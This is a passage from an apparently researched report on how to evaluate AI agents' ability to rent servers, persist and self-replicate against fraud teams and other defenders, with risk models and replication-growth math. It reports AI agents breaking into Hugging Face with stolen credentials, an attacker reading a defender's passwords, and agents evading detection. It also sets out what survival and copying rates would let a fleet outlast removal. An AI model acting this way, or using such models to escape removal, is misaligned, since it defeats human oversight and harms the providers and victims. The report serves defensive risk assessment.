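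Suppose, for example, that 20 intrusions took place in June. Victims noticed ten within a week, and the other ten will not be discovered for a year. Anyone counting in December would know of only the first ten and conclude that discovery takes less than a week, when the true average is about six months.

Noisy agents are also easier to find. The OpenAI agents took about 17,600 actions in their attack on Hugging Face, and earlier agents had crashed one of OpenAI's own servers. An agent that entered one system, took little and left would have given defenders far fewer chances to notice it.

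The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction. They leave out many attempts that ordinary defences stopped at once, because these rarely make the news. Forlini notes that even in the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents' actions failed. The published cases therefore probably leave out both the best and the worst results for defenders, and nobody knows how many there are of either.

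Anthropic's review is less exposed to this problem because it found the intrusions in the developer's records and could count them whether or not the victims noticed. At most one of the three organisations had noticed, which is the closest thing available to an unbiased detection rate for victims. But the sample is so small that, if the third organisation did notice, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

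### Why these agents were easier to stop

In all of these incidents, the agents ran on machines that their developers or testers controlled, so somebody could end them by switching the models off. When OpenAI finally recognised the problem on 20 July, it could stop its tests without a court order or help from a hosting company.

None of the agents is reported to have bought its own servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed credentials and other people's accounts, so identity and payment checks on new customers played little part. The incidents are evidence about human response and security monitoring, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a cloud provider would have refused an agent's order or closed its account.

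The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, not to survive, and they could be cautious about damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested only a simulation of the result. Agents with more to lose from discovery might have hidden better, or done more damage once noticed.

However, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the delay with a model in ordinary use should be shorter than the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. But the company made this claim when it already knew what the guardrails would have had to catch.

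## Tests that include an active defender

The agents in the 2026 incidents met real defenders by accident, so nobody could rerun the events without the defenders to measure their effect. Testers can make that comparison in a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks and defence. Its machines are usually virtual but run real operating systems and software, so an attacker needs much the same techniques as on a real network.

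In a static range, only the attacker changes the environment. An agent can scan every machine and guess passwords for hours, and nobody will respond. A responsive range adds an active defender, a person or program that watches for the intruder and can cut its connection, change passwords or shut machines down. Researchers have built responsive ranges for hacking tests, but none of the replication tests described earlier includes an active defender against an agent that rents servers.

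### AISI's ranges

In AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

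The range has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Agents in the range also have no reason to avoid detection, so their scores don't show whether they could.

In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of monitoring among the weaknesses of standard hacking tests and described AISI's plans for ranges with defensive tools. In July 2026, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders.

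A harder range called Zero Energy followed in December 2026. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has no deliberately planted attack route, and its machines run endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks suspicious activity on a single computer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI acknowledging that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

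Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that Zero Energy still has no security team and no human or AI incident response. Its software could block a program, but nobody would then look for whoever had launched it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. A team that needed about two days to notice intruders, as Hugging Face did, would have been too slow, but a more alert team might have had plenty of time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

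Models' skill at avoiding detection may not improve as fast as their skill at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. A test range without defenders would show the improvement in attacking, but not that the model had barely improved at avoiding detection.

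### AI defenders on the same networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an active defender by running the same attacks with and without one. The first runs had no defender. On the smaller of two commercial training networks, Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags (hidden markers that prove an attacker got in) in 77 minutes. On the larger, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27. Opus 4.6 also captured 67 of 164 flags, or 41%, across eight networks from the open-source platform MHBench, with an hour for each network. In two professional exercises supplied by the company CYBER RANGES, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper, it took over both networks. The paper summarises these results as a success rate of 41% to 100%.

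The researchers then added AI defenders to two of the MHBench networks and both professional exercises. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The defenders had administrator passwords and knew the layout of the network, which the attacker had to discover. In the professional exercises, they also had a 30-minute head start.

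| Network | Attacker's result with no defender | With Opus 4.6 defending | With alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on one of them | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, defender on one of them | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21, depending on the machine | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
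| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours | 11 of 13 in under 5 hours |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions | 0 in about 7 hours | 0 in under 5 hours |

The paper's main claim is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but its table includes weaker results. With a defender on a single machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini made no difference to the number of machines lost at the technology company. The 55% appears to come from dividing the six machines lost under Opus 4.6's defence by the 11 lost without a defender. Those 11 came from the attacker's better run of two without a defender. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took only six machines, the same number as against Opus 4.6.

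The complete shutouts also need a caveat. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set the firewalls to reject traffic, which made every server unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but it would also have locked out the company's staff and customers. The scoring counted only flags, so it didn't penalize the defenders for the outage.

At the technology company, Opus 4.6 changed all the passwords for the Windows network but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system and found a new administrator password in its log of the defender's commands. alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. The earlier detection was of little use, however, because alias2-mini changed no passwords and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour.

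Neither Opus 4.6 nor alias2-mini lost any machines in the healthcare and government exercise. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The other model, alias2-mini, never detected the attack and had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine. The paper attributes the lack of losses mostly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place. However, an attacker facing no defender had eventually got past those protections, so a longer session might have ended differently.

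The paper reports one outcome for each combination of network, strategy and defender, and acknowledges that the variation between runs calls for statistical testing. It also says that the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a quieter one.

### Charging defenders for lost service

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, avoided the unreachable-server problem by penalizing every defensive action. Their range had 37 virtual machines, including simulated employees who sent emails and opened files. Lore, an automated program that is not a language model, attacked the range for two hours at a time. The defender could only switch a machine off or disconnect it from other parts of the network.

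Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every time step, the defender's cost was:

cost = confidentiality and integrity ratings of every machine the attacker controls + availability ratings of every machine the defender has switched off

The penalty for isolating a machine from the network was half its availability rating. The payroll server, for example, had an availability rating of 5 and other ratings of 2 and 5. The penalty was 7 per time step for losing it to the attacker, 5 for switching it off, and 2.5 for isolating it.

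The study covered 134 runs, plus a small comparison with five people who had experience of analysing security logs. These are the average total costs with simulated employees at work, where lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that heads for the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| AI trained in a simulator | 14,270 | 13,205 |
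| AI trained in a simulator with false alarms added | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Experienced people | 2,875 (two people) | 2,956 (three people) |

Against the wide-ranging attacker, the people did far better than any program. The attacker did almost the same damage against the AI trained without false alarms (a cost of 1,815) as against the people (1,806), but the AI's defensive actions cost 12,456 and the people's only 1,069. The simulated employees' ordinary work explains little of this gap, because the AI's defensive actions cost 11,503 even in runs without those employees. The paper describes the AI's strategy as aggressive because alerts about related parts of the network could lead it to act against a machine.

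Against the narrower attacker, doing nothing cost slightly less on average than having a person defend. The three people's costs ranged from 2,372 to 3,497, so the small difference in averages means little. Still, the result shows that even a skilled defender can cost about as much as the attack they are meant to stop. Providers face the same trade-off when they decide how readily to suspend accounts.

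### A resource test with defenders

The same design could test resource acquisition. The version here is a proposal, since no published replication test described so far works this way.

The agent would receive some simulated money, a set of model weights and an instruction to keep the model running for as long as possible. It would deal with:

- a cloud provider that gives each sign-up a fraud score, refuses the worst and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer
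- limits on new accounts, such as no GPUs until the customer has paid a bill
- reviews that take hours or days and may come back with a question
- suspension at any time, with a right of appeal
- a payment firm that can decline a card, freeze a balance or reverse a payment a week later
- a human reviewer who sees what a provider's employee would see, but not the record of the agent's reasoning

In a hypothetical run with invented numbers, the agent signs up on day 1 and gets a middling fraud score. The reviewer asks what the server is for and approves an ordinary machine on day 2. The agent pays its first bill on day 9, and the provider lets it rent two GPUs on day 12. On day 15 the payment firm reverses the payment and the provider suspends the account. By then the agent has held two GPUs for three days, or 144 GPU-hours. A test of task completion might have recorded a success on day 1,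 when the agent signed up.

The provider would also need simulated legitimate customers, some with unusual habits, and the reviewer should not know which accounts belong to the agent. Following Nyberg and colleagues, the test would penalize the defenders for each legitimate customer they refused or suspended. Otherwise they could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone.

Testers should report how long the agent survived separately from how much computing power it held. Running 100 processors for 30 days takes as many processor-hours as running 7,200 for ten hours, so a combined total would hide the difference. Testers should also record why each run ended, because if the agent ran out of money or gave up, the fraud team didn't stop it. A run that is still going on day 30 should be recorded as "at least 30 days", which matters when survival times are used in a risk estimate.

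Each agent would then face the same simulated world with no defences, with automatic checks only, and with both automatic checks and the human reviewer. Repeated runs would show how much each layer contributes. The undefended runs would also help reveal mistakes in the set-up. In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, a fault crippled the attacker for several rounds. The team credited the defenders until they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing.

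The defenders' instructions and records must stay out of the agent's reach. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the attacker and defender to separate machines.

A month-long test could take less than a month if the simulation skipped ahead whenever the agent was only waiting, while still charging it rent for the skipped time. This would hide some failures that come with long periods of real work. In hacking sessions of more than eight hours, for example, the scaffolding had to condense the agent's record, and the agent lost passwords it had already found. Some tests should therefore run in real time.

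### Whether simulated defenders behave like real ones

If designers write the fraud rules after watching agents sign up, the rules may catch those agents and few others. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind, because they sorted alerts into types after observing the same attacker and simulated employees for a week. Rules written without agents in mind can have the opposite problem and miss them. SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course page, describes an intrusion in which an agent moved slowly through a company's live network. Its actions set off alerts, but none was serious enough to summon anyone, because the company had tuned its detection for human attackers.

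The best remedy is to have one team write the rules and another build the agent, and to finalise the rules before any agent runs. Testers could also hold back some rules for a final round and report results for a lenient, a typical and a strict provider. FrontierCyber, a hacking benchmark from Irregular, uses real systems with their own defences and no planted flaws. Its designers estimate each task's difficulty in advance and tie every score to a dated snapshot of the systems, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains. A snapshot makes two models' scores comparable, but it becomes less realistic as fraudsters and providers adapt to each other.

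An agent may also realise that the provider is fake, as some models in RepliBench did before refusing to continue. Testers can search the agent's reasoning for such suspicions and report the results with and without those runs, though an agent might not write its suspicions down. Testers could also have the agent rent a cheap server from a real provider, openly and in the testers' own name. If it behaved very differently there than at the same stage of the simulation, the simulated scores would be doubtful.

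Providers keep their real fraud rules secret because fraudsters would exploit them. A test can still include a provider's fraud system by treating it as a black box. Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, took this approach when they tested how well AI agents could strengthen a network with Microsoft Defender, a commercial product, without access to its inner workings. A cloud provider could similarly connect a copy of its fraud system to the simulation and return only its decisions. Testers would learn how often it stopped an agent, but not why. The provider would have to promise not to update the copy between two models' runs, or the comparison would be unfair.

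People are the most expensive part. At an assumed $60 an hour, having a reviewer on duty around the clock for 30 days would cost $43,200 per run. But a reviewer only needs to see the doubtful cases. If a run produced 40 of them and each took five minutes, reviewing them would cost $200.

AI reviewers could be cheaper still, since a single AI defender covering a whole MHBench network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session. But AI reviewers are harder to trust, given alias2-mini's blunders and the gap between people and programs in Nyberg and colleagues' study. A sensible compromise would be to give people and the AI reviewer the same few hundred cases, then use the AI alone only for the kinds of case on which they agree.

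### Testing on live services

A test on a live service would avoid most of these problems, but without the provider's permission it could break the law and would take staff time away from real abuse. The best available option is to run the test with the provider's consent. Companies already hire specialists to try to break into their networks, under contracts that set out what the specialists may do.

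A contract for a resource test could limit the number of accounts, the spending and the dates, and name people on both sides who can stop the test. A few managers at the provider would know about the test, but the fraud team would not, because otherwise it would be looking for the agent. The provider should tell the fraud team afterwards and should not use the results to judge individual employees. If the agent needed false identity documents, the testers would have to make them for invented people, and would need legal advice even with the provider's agreement.

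The provider can consent only for itself. The card's issuing bank, the payment firm and any company that checks identity documents would each have to agree too, or the testers would have to simulate them. The testers would also have to stop the agent from contacting outsiders, so the provider would lose one of its main signals, complaints from victims. The testers could send realistic complaints themselves, but they would have to guess the timing.

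The providers that volunteered would probably be those most confident in their checks. Sellers with looser checks would have less reason to take part, and bulletproof hosts would have none. Yet an agent that large providers had refused would go to these companies. A live test would therefore measure only the stricter part of the market, and testers would have to simulate the lenient sellers and assume how lenient they are.

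## Adding defences to a risk estimate

A test with simulated or consenting providers would show how one agent fares against one set of defences. To judge whether the agent could cross an operational threshold in the real world, evaluators would still have to combine the result with evidence about everything the test left out. Engineers have long done this by breaking a possible accident into smaller events, giving each one a probability and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The paper cautions that the method assumes people can identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance. This is harder for an AI agent than for a cooling pump, because the agent can improvise.

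### A chain of conditional probabilities

Suppose evaluators want to know the chance that an agent rents a server and keeps it running for 30 days. The agent has to obtain money, pass the provider's checks, get the model running and survive until day 30. The chance that it does all four is:

P(success) = P(funds) × P(checks | funds) × P(running | funds, checks) × P(30 days | funds, checks, running)

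The vertical bar means "given". A sandbox score can supply one of these numbers only if the test reproduced the conditions after the bar. A score for installing a model on a server might supply the third number, but a score from a sign-up form with no fraud checks can't supply the second.

Some agents would also have to obtain their own weights first, which adds a step to the chain. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may also need specialised hardware.

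Multiplying the average success rates of separately measured steps gives the correct overall rate only if the steps are independent. Suppose half of all providers are lenient and half are strict. An agent passes the checks 90% of the time at a lenient provider and 10% of the time at a strict one. Once opened, its account has an 80% chance of lasting 30 days at a lenient provider and a 20% chance at a strict one. Both steps average 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the agent completes both steps 72% of the time at lenient providers and 2% at strict ones, or 37% overall. The multiplied estimate is too low because most accounts that pass the checks are at lenient providers, where they are also likely to survive.

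Multiplying averages can also give a figure that is too high. Suppose testers give an agent an account paid for with legitimate funds and find that such accounts last 30 days 70% of the time. Outside the test, the agent obtains money 80% of the time, but seven times out of eight it does so with stolen cards, and accounts paid for with stolen cards last 30 days only 10% of the time. With the other two steps left out, multiplying 80% by 70% gives 56%. The correct figure is 14%, because the agent usually gets its money in a way that makes its account easier to detect.

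### The cost of a failed attempt

A score such as pass@10 assumes that a failed attempt never prevents the next one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent passes a provider's checks in 7% of attempts. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. If each failed attempt also has a 20% chance of ending the run, perhaps because a fraud team freezes the agent's money, the chance of success within ten attempts falls to about 26%.

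To see why, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the run. The agent gets another attempt only if it fails and gets away with it, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − d). It succeeds on exactly the third attempt, for example, with probability q × q × p. Adding up the chances for all ten attempts gives:

chance of success within ten attempts = p(1 − q^10)/(1 − q)

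Here q is 0.93 × 0.8 = 0.744, so the formula gives about 0.26. A failed attempt ends another 69% of runs, and in the remaining 5% the agent has failed ten times but can still try again.

Allowing more attempts would hardly help this agent. Even with no limit, its chance of success would reach only about 27%, whereas without the penalty it would almost certainly succeed eventually. The penalty affects a more reliable agent much less. If an agent succeeded in 50% of attempts, the same 20% penalty would lower its chance of success within ten attempts from 99.9% to 83%.

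RepliBench's count of task families with a pass@10 above 50% would treat both of these agents as successes, even though their chances are 26% and 83% once failure has consequences. To add defences to an estimate, evaluators need the success rate for a single attempt.

The formula assumes that p and d stay the same throughout. An agent would do better than 26% if it learned from its failures, and worse if providers told each other about their refusals. The value of d also depends on the kind of failure. An agent may lose only an email address when a sign-up is declined, while a detected break-in may lead investigators to its other accounts.

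### How many processors an agent could keep

An operational threshold may require many machines at once, so evaluators also have to estimate the size of an agent's fleet. Suppose an agent opens 10 accounts a day with 8 processors each, and providers close each account after 5 days on average. These inputs are illustrative too. The agent gains 80 processors a day, and its fleet grows until it is also losing 80 a day:

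processors running = processors gained per day × average life in days = 80 × 5 = 400

Queueing theorists call this rule Little's law, and it applies to anything with a steady inflow. For example, a hotel that checks in 80 guests a day for an average of 5 nights has 400 guests. To reach 1,000 processors without opening accounts any faster, the agent would need its accounts to last 12.5 days on average. Alternatively, it could open 25 accounts a day and keep losing them after 5 days.

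An average account life of 5 days means that defenders shut down about 20% of the running accounts each day. If that removal rate stayed constant, the agent's fleet would grow to about 250 processors after 5 days and 380 after 15.

A fleet of accounts can last longer than any single account in it. At the same removal rate, only about one account in 400 would survive for 30 days, but the agent could still meet the invented threshold of 100 processors for 30 days by replacing the accounts it lost. To hold 100 processors, it would need an average account life of only 1.25 days. For a threshold like this, the last number in the probability chain should therefore be the chance that the fleet survives, because using the chance that a single account survives would greatly understate the agent's capability.

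Little's law also makes different defences comparable. If providers refused two of the ten accounts each day, the fleet would level off at 320 processors. Closing accounts after 4 days instead of 5 would have the same effect, so providers could choose whichever turned away fewer legitimate customers.

The agent must also be able to pay for the processors. If all 400 were GPUs at $2 an hour each, they would cost $19,200 a day, and an agent without that income would have to steal or use fewer. The rule also assumes a constant inflow of 10 accounts a day, which would not be true if each new copy opened its own accounts.

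Finally, a short test can easily underestimate the average life. Suppose 90% of accounts last one day and 10% last 41 days, for an average of 5 days. Someone who stopped the test after 30 days and counted the surviving accounts as having lasted exactly 30 would calculate an average of 3.9 days and a fleet of 312. Recording these accounts as "at least 30 days" lets a statistician correct for the missing time.

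### Where the inputs could come from

Ideally, evaluators would test every step in close to real conditions or look up how often it has succeeded in the past. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) concludes that historical data is lacking and that such tests are not feasible. Evaluators therefore have to piece their inputs together from several imperfect sources.

Cloud providers and payment firms hold the most relevant data. They know how many sign-ups they refuse and how long abusive accounts were open before they closed them. But they publish little of this, and their records identify only the abusers they caught. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give widely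 different values for the same statistic.

Criminal precedents can fill part of the gap, particularly if researchers question victims directly. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed 27 estimates and based its own partly on a nationally representative UK government survey of businesses. Such a survey can include unreported crimes, but not crimes the victims never noticed. The closest precedents for an agent's account life are cryptocurrency miners, but evaluators would have to adjust for an agent's quieter behaviour. The detection delays in the 2026 incidents are a poor substitute because they leave out undetected intrusions and sometimes include time after the agent had stopped.

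Tests that include defences can measure how well AI agents themselves withstand them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a self-replication test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that agents have deployed, to reclaim resources. An agent's survival time in such a test would show whether it could keep up with routine removals, but would be a poor estimate of its survival time against a provider's abuse team, which can investigate one account and use what it learns to find others.

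Where there is no data, evaluators can ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants. In the paper, Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

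Experts can also estimate the same risk under two sets of conditions. In GovAI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that included financial losses from cybercrime, also used scenarios of AI progress for many of its questions. Evaluators could ask fraud specialists how long an agent's account would last with and without a human reviewer, and use the difference to estimate the reviewer's effect.

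### Published models of cyber misuse

The most detailed published models in this area cover people who use AI to commit cybercrime. An agent running independently would differ from these criminals in important ways, but the same modelling methods apply to both.

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk group SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each scenario, they calculated:

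expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They split the chance of success into as many as 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The chance for each step depends on success in the previous one and on the AI's score on one of two hacking benchmarks. Several steps depend on the same score, so the model accounts for a more capable AI being likely to do better at all of them. A shared cause on the defenders' side, like the lenient providers in the earlier example, would have to be added to the model separately.

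Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five invented experts. The researchers then combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the harm, producing a range of results. Each calculation used one expert's estimates throughout, so that someone who was pessimistic about one input stayed pessimistic about the rest.

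With the best AI available in late 2025, estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but the size of the increase was very uncertain. Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and the experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the model's. The two mostly agreed on probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another more about quantities than about probabilities. This would be a serious problem for estimating fleet size, which depends on how many accounts are opened per day and how many days each one lasts.

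Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and they did not model in detail how defenders might respond to AI. Their estimates still partly account for existing defences, because the starting figures come from real attacks on companies that had some protection. No comparable record exists for agents renting servers, so evaluators would have to add the defences explicitly. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong discussion, the modellers say the main limitation of their approach is probably its reliance on two benchmarks. They are working to add other evidence, including results from cyber ranges.

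*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Murray and colleagues also used one. Modellers can combine benchmark scores, incident reports and expert opinion in the network, and update the result when new evidence arrives. Jackson, Raman and colleagues apply the method to phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. A large network can require more estimates than experts can reliably give.

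A simpler model appears in Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. It concerns worms that destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, and excludes worms that can rewrite themselves after release. The researchers divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that it could launch a major attack by the chance that it would want to, which gives a probability p_i. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then:

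P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)(1 − p_4)(1 − p_5)

Multiplying this by the likely damage gives the expected loss. Halstead and Righetti supplied their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 people responding in each of two rounds. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. The model's estimate of the extra expected loss was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with 90% confidence intervals that typically spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

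Halstead and Righetti could check these figures against history. Two such worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, which implies about a 13% chance of another each year and an expected loss of around $1 billion a year. When they asked respondents directly about total damage from all data-destroying worms in 2026, assuming no further AI progress, the median answers were $10 billion to $15 billion. The researchers found this implausible because it was about ten times what past attacks suggest. An estimate for independently running agents could be just as far off, and there would be no past cases to check it against.

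### Changing the least certain input tenfold

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result depends on it. Applied to the two worked examples, a tenfold change has very different effects:

| Input and its original value | Result at a tenth of that value | Original result | Result at ten times that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average account life: 5 days | 40 processors | 400 processors | 4,000 processors |
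| Chance that a failed attempt ends the run: 20% | 48% succeed within ten attempts | 26% | 7%, with the chance capped at 100% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds: 7% | 3% succeed within ten attempts | 26% | 92% |

In the fleet example, the average account life is probably the least certain input, because nobody has measured it for AI agents. The fleet's size is directly proportional to it, so if the true value could be anywhere from half a day to 50 days, the fleet could level off anywhere from 40 to 4,000 processors, and the evaluators could not say whether the agent would reach 1,000. By contrast, making failure a tenth as dangerous would less than double the chance of success within ten attempts. Evaluators with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring account lives before refining the penalty for failure.

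They can also turn the uncertainty into a probability. Suppose their best guess is still 5 days, and they are 90% confident that the true average is between 1.6 and 16 days. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 10% chance that the average is at least 12.5 days, which is enough for 1,000 processors. If they keep the same best guess but widen the range to between half a day and 50 days, the chance rises to about 26%, so being less sure makes the threshold more of a concern.

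Uncertainty in the inputs also compounds. If a result is the product of three inputs, each with a range that spans a factor of ten, the result's range spans a factor of about 54 when the errors are independent and 1,000 when they all go in the same direction. Halstead and Righetti prefer simple models partly because a model with more inputs is more likely to have correlated ones that amplify its errors.

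### A range, a date and a trigger for revision

If the estimate that the agent would level off at 400 processors comes with a range, such as "probably between 130 and 1,300, with about a 10% chance of exceeding 1,000", decision-makers can judge how much to rely on it. Whether a developer should relax its safeguards because of such an estimate is a separate question, but a single number would not be a sound basis for the decision.

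An estimate also needs a date because both agents and defences change. In the worm survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected AI to provide the specified help with exploits in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti wrote that both forecasts now appeared conservative. They had not tested Mythos's exploit-writing in depth, but found it hard to rule out that a version with published weights and no safeguards would meet their definition. A reader who saw the forecasts without their dates could easily mistake them for current opinion.

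The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that models of AI-enabled cyber threats need regular updates. The next scheduled review may come too late if a new model doubles the success rate or a large provider drops a check just a week after the last one. Evaluators can say in advance which events would make them reconsider the estimate, such as a large rise in a sandbox score, a change in providers' sign-up rules or a confirmed case of an agent running independently. Someone also has to be responsible for watching for these events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue in their paper on open problems that progress will depend on institutions able to maintain risk models over time.

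A trigger works best when it is a number that the estimate predicts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes Bayesian statistics as a standard tool for updating beliefs as evidence emerges, but even a simple comparison can show when an update is due. If the average account life is 5 days and the removal rate is constant, about 2% of accounts should last at least 20 days, or five or six of the 300 that the example agent opens in a month. If providers traced the accounts and found that 30 had lasted that long, the average life would be nearer 9 days, and the fleet would level off at about 700 processors instead of 400.

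## Whether defences hold against many copies

The 400-processor fleet in the previous section levelled off because the agent opened ten accounts a day regardless of the fleet's size. If every copy can make further copies, more are added each day as the population grows, and removing a fixed share each day may not stop that growth.

### When copying outpaces removal

Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate of c per day, and defenders remove each running copy at a rate of r per day. The expected number of copies is then:

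copies after t days = starting copies × e^((c − r)t)

The population grows if c is larger than r and shrinks if r is larger. A copy lasts 1/r days on average, so it makes c/r copies of itself before defenders remove it. Epidemiologists use a similar ratio for infectious diseases, because an outbreak grows when each patient infects more than one other person.

Palisade's simulator, which doesn't model defenders removing copies, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate, a copy takes about 76 minutes on average to make another (the doubling time divided by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2). Defenders would halt the growth only if they removed copies in less than 76 minutes on average. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercises, an AI defender contained the attacker after 48 minutes, which would be fast enough. But Hugging Face took about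 two days to notice its intruders. A population growing at Palisade's pace could double 54 times in two days, so it would run out of targets long before anyone responded.

An average can also be misleading. Suppose copies last 10 minutes on the half of servers that somebody monitors and two hours on the other half. The average is 65 minutes, short enough to stop the growth if each new copy lands on a random server. But if copies mostly spread within their own network, those on unmonitored networks will keep multiplying, because two hours is above the 76-minute threshold for growth.

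A small population can die out by luck even when copying is faster than removal. Take a single copy. Either defenders remove it before it copies itself, with probability r/(c + r), or it copies itself first, with probability c/(c + r). In the second case there are two copies, and both of their lines of descendants have to die out. If x is the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out, then:

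x = r/(c + r) + c/(c + r) × x²

When c is larger than r, the solution that applies is x = r/c. If there are n copies at the start, all n lines have to die out, which gives a standard result:

chance that all copies die out = (r/c)^n

At Palisade's copying rate and an average life of two hours, r/c is 76/120, or 63%. A single copy's line would die out 63% of the time, but the lines of ten copies would all die out only 1% of the time, so defenders have a much better chance if they act while there are few copies.

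The formula assumes that the copies' fates are independent, so defenders learn nothing about the others by removing one. Suppose instead that investigators have a 10% chance of finding something that exposes every copy at once. Ten copies would then die out about 11% of the time instead of 1%. For 1,000 copies, the chance would be about 10%, whereas the formula gives practically zero.
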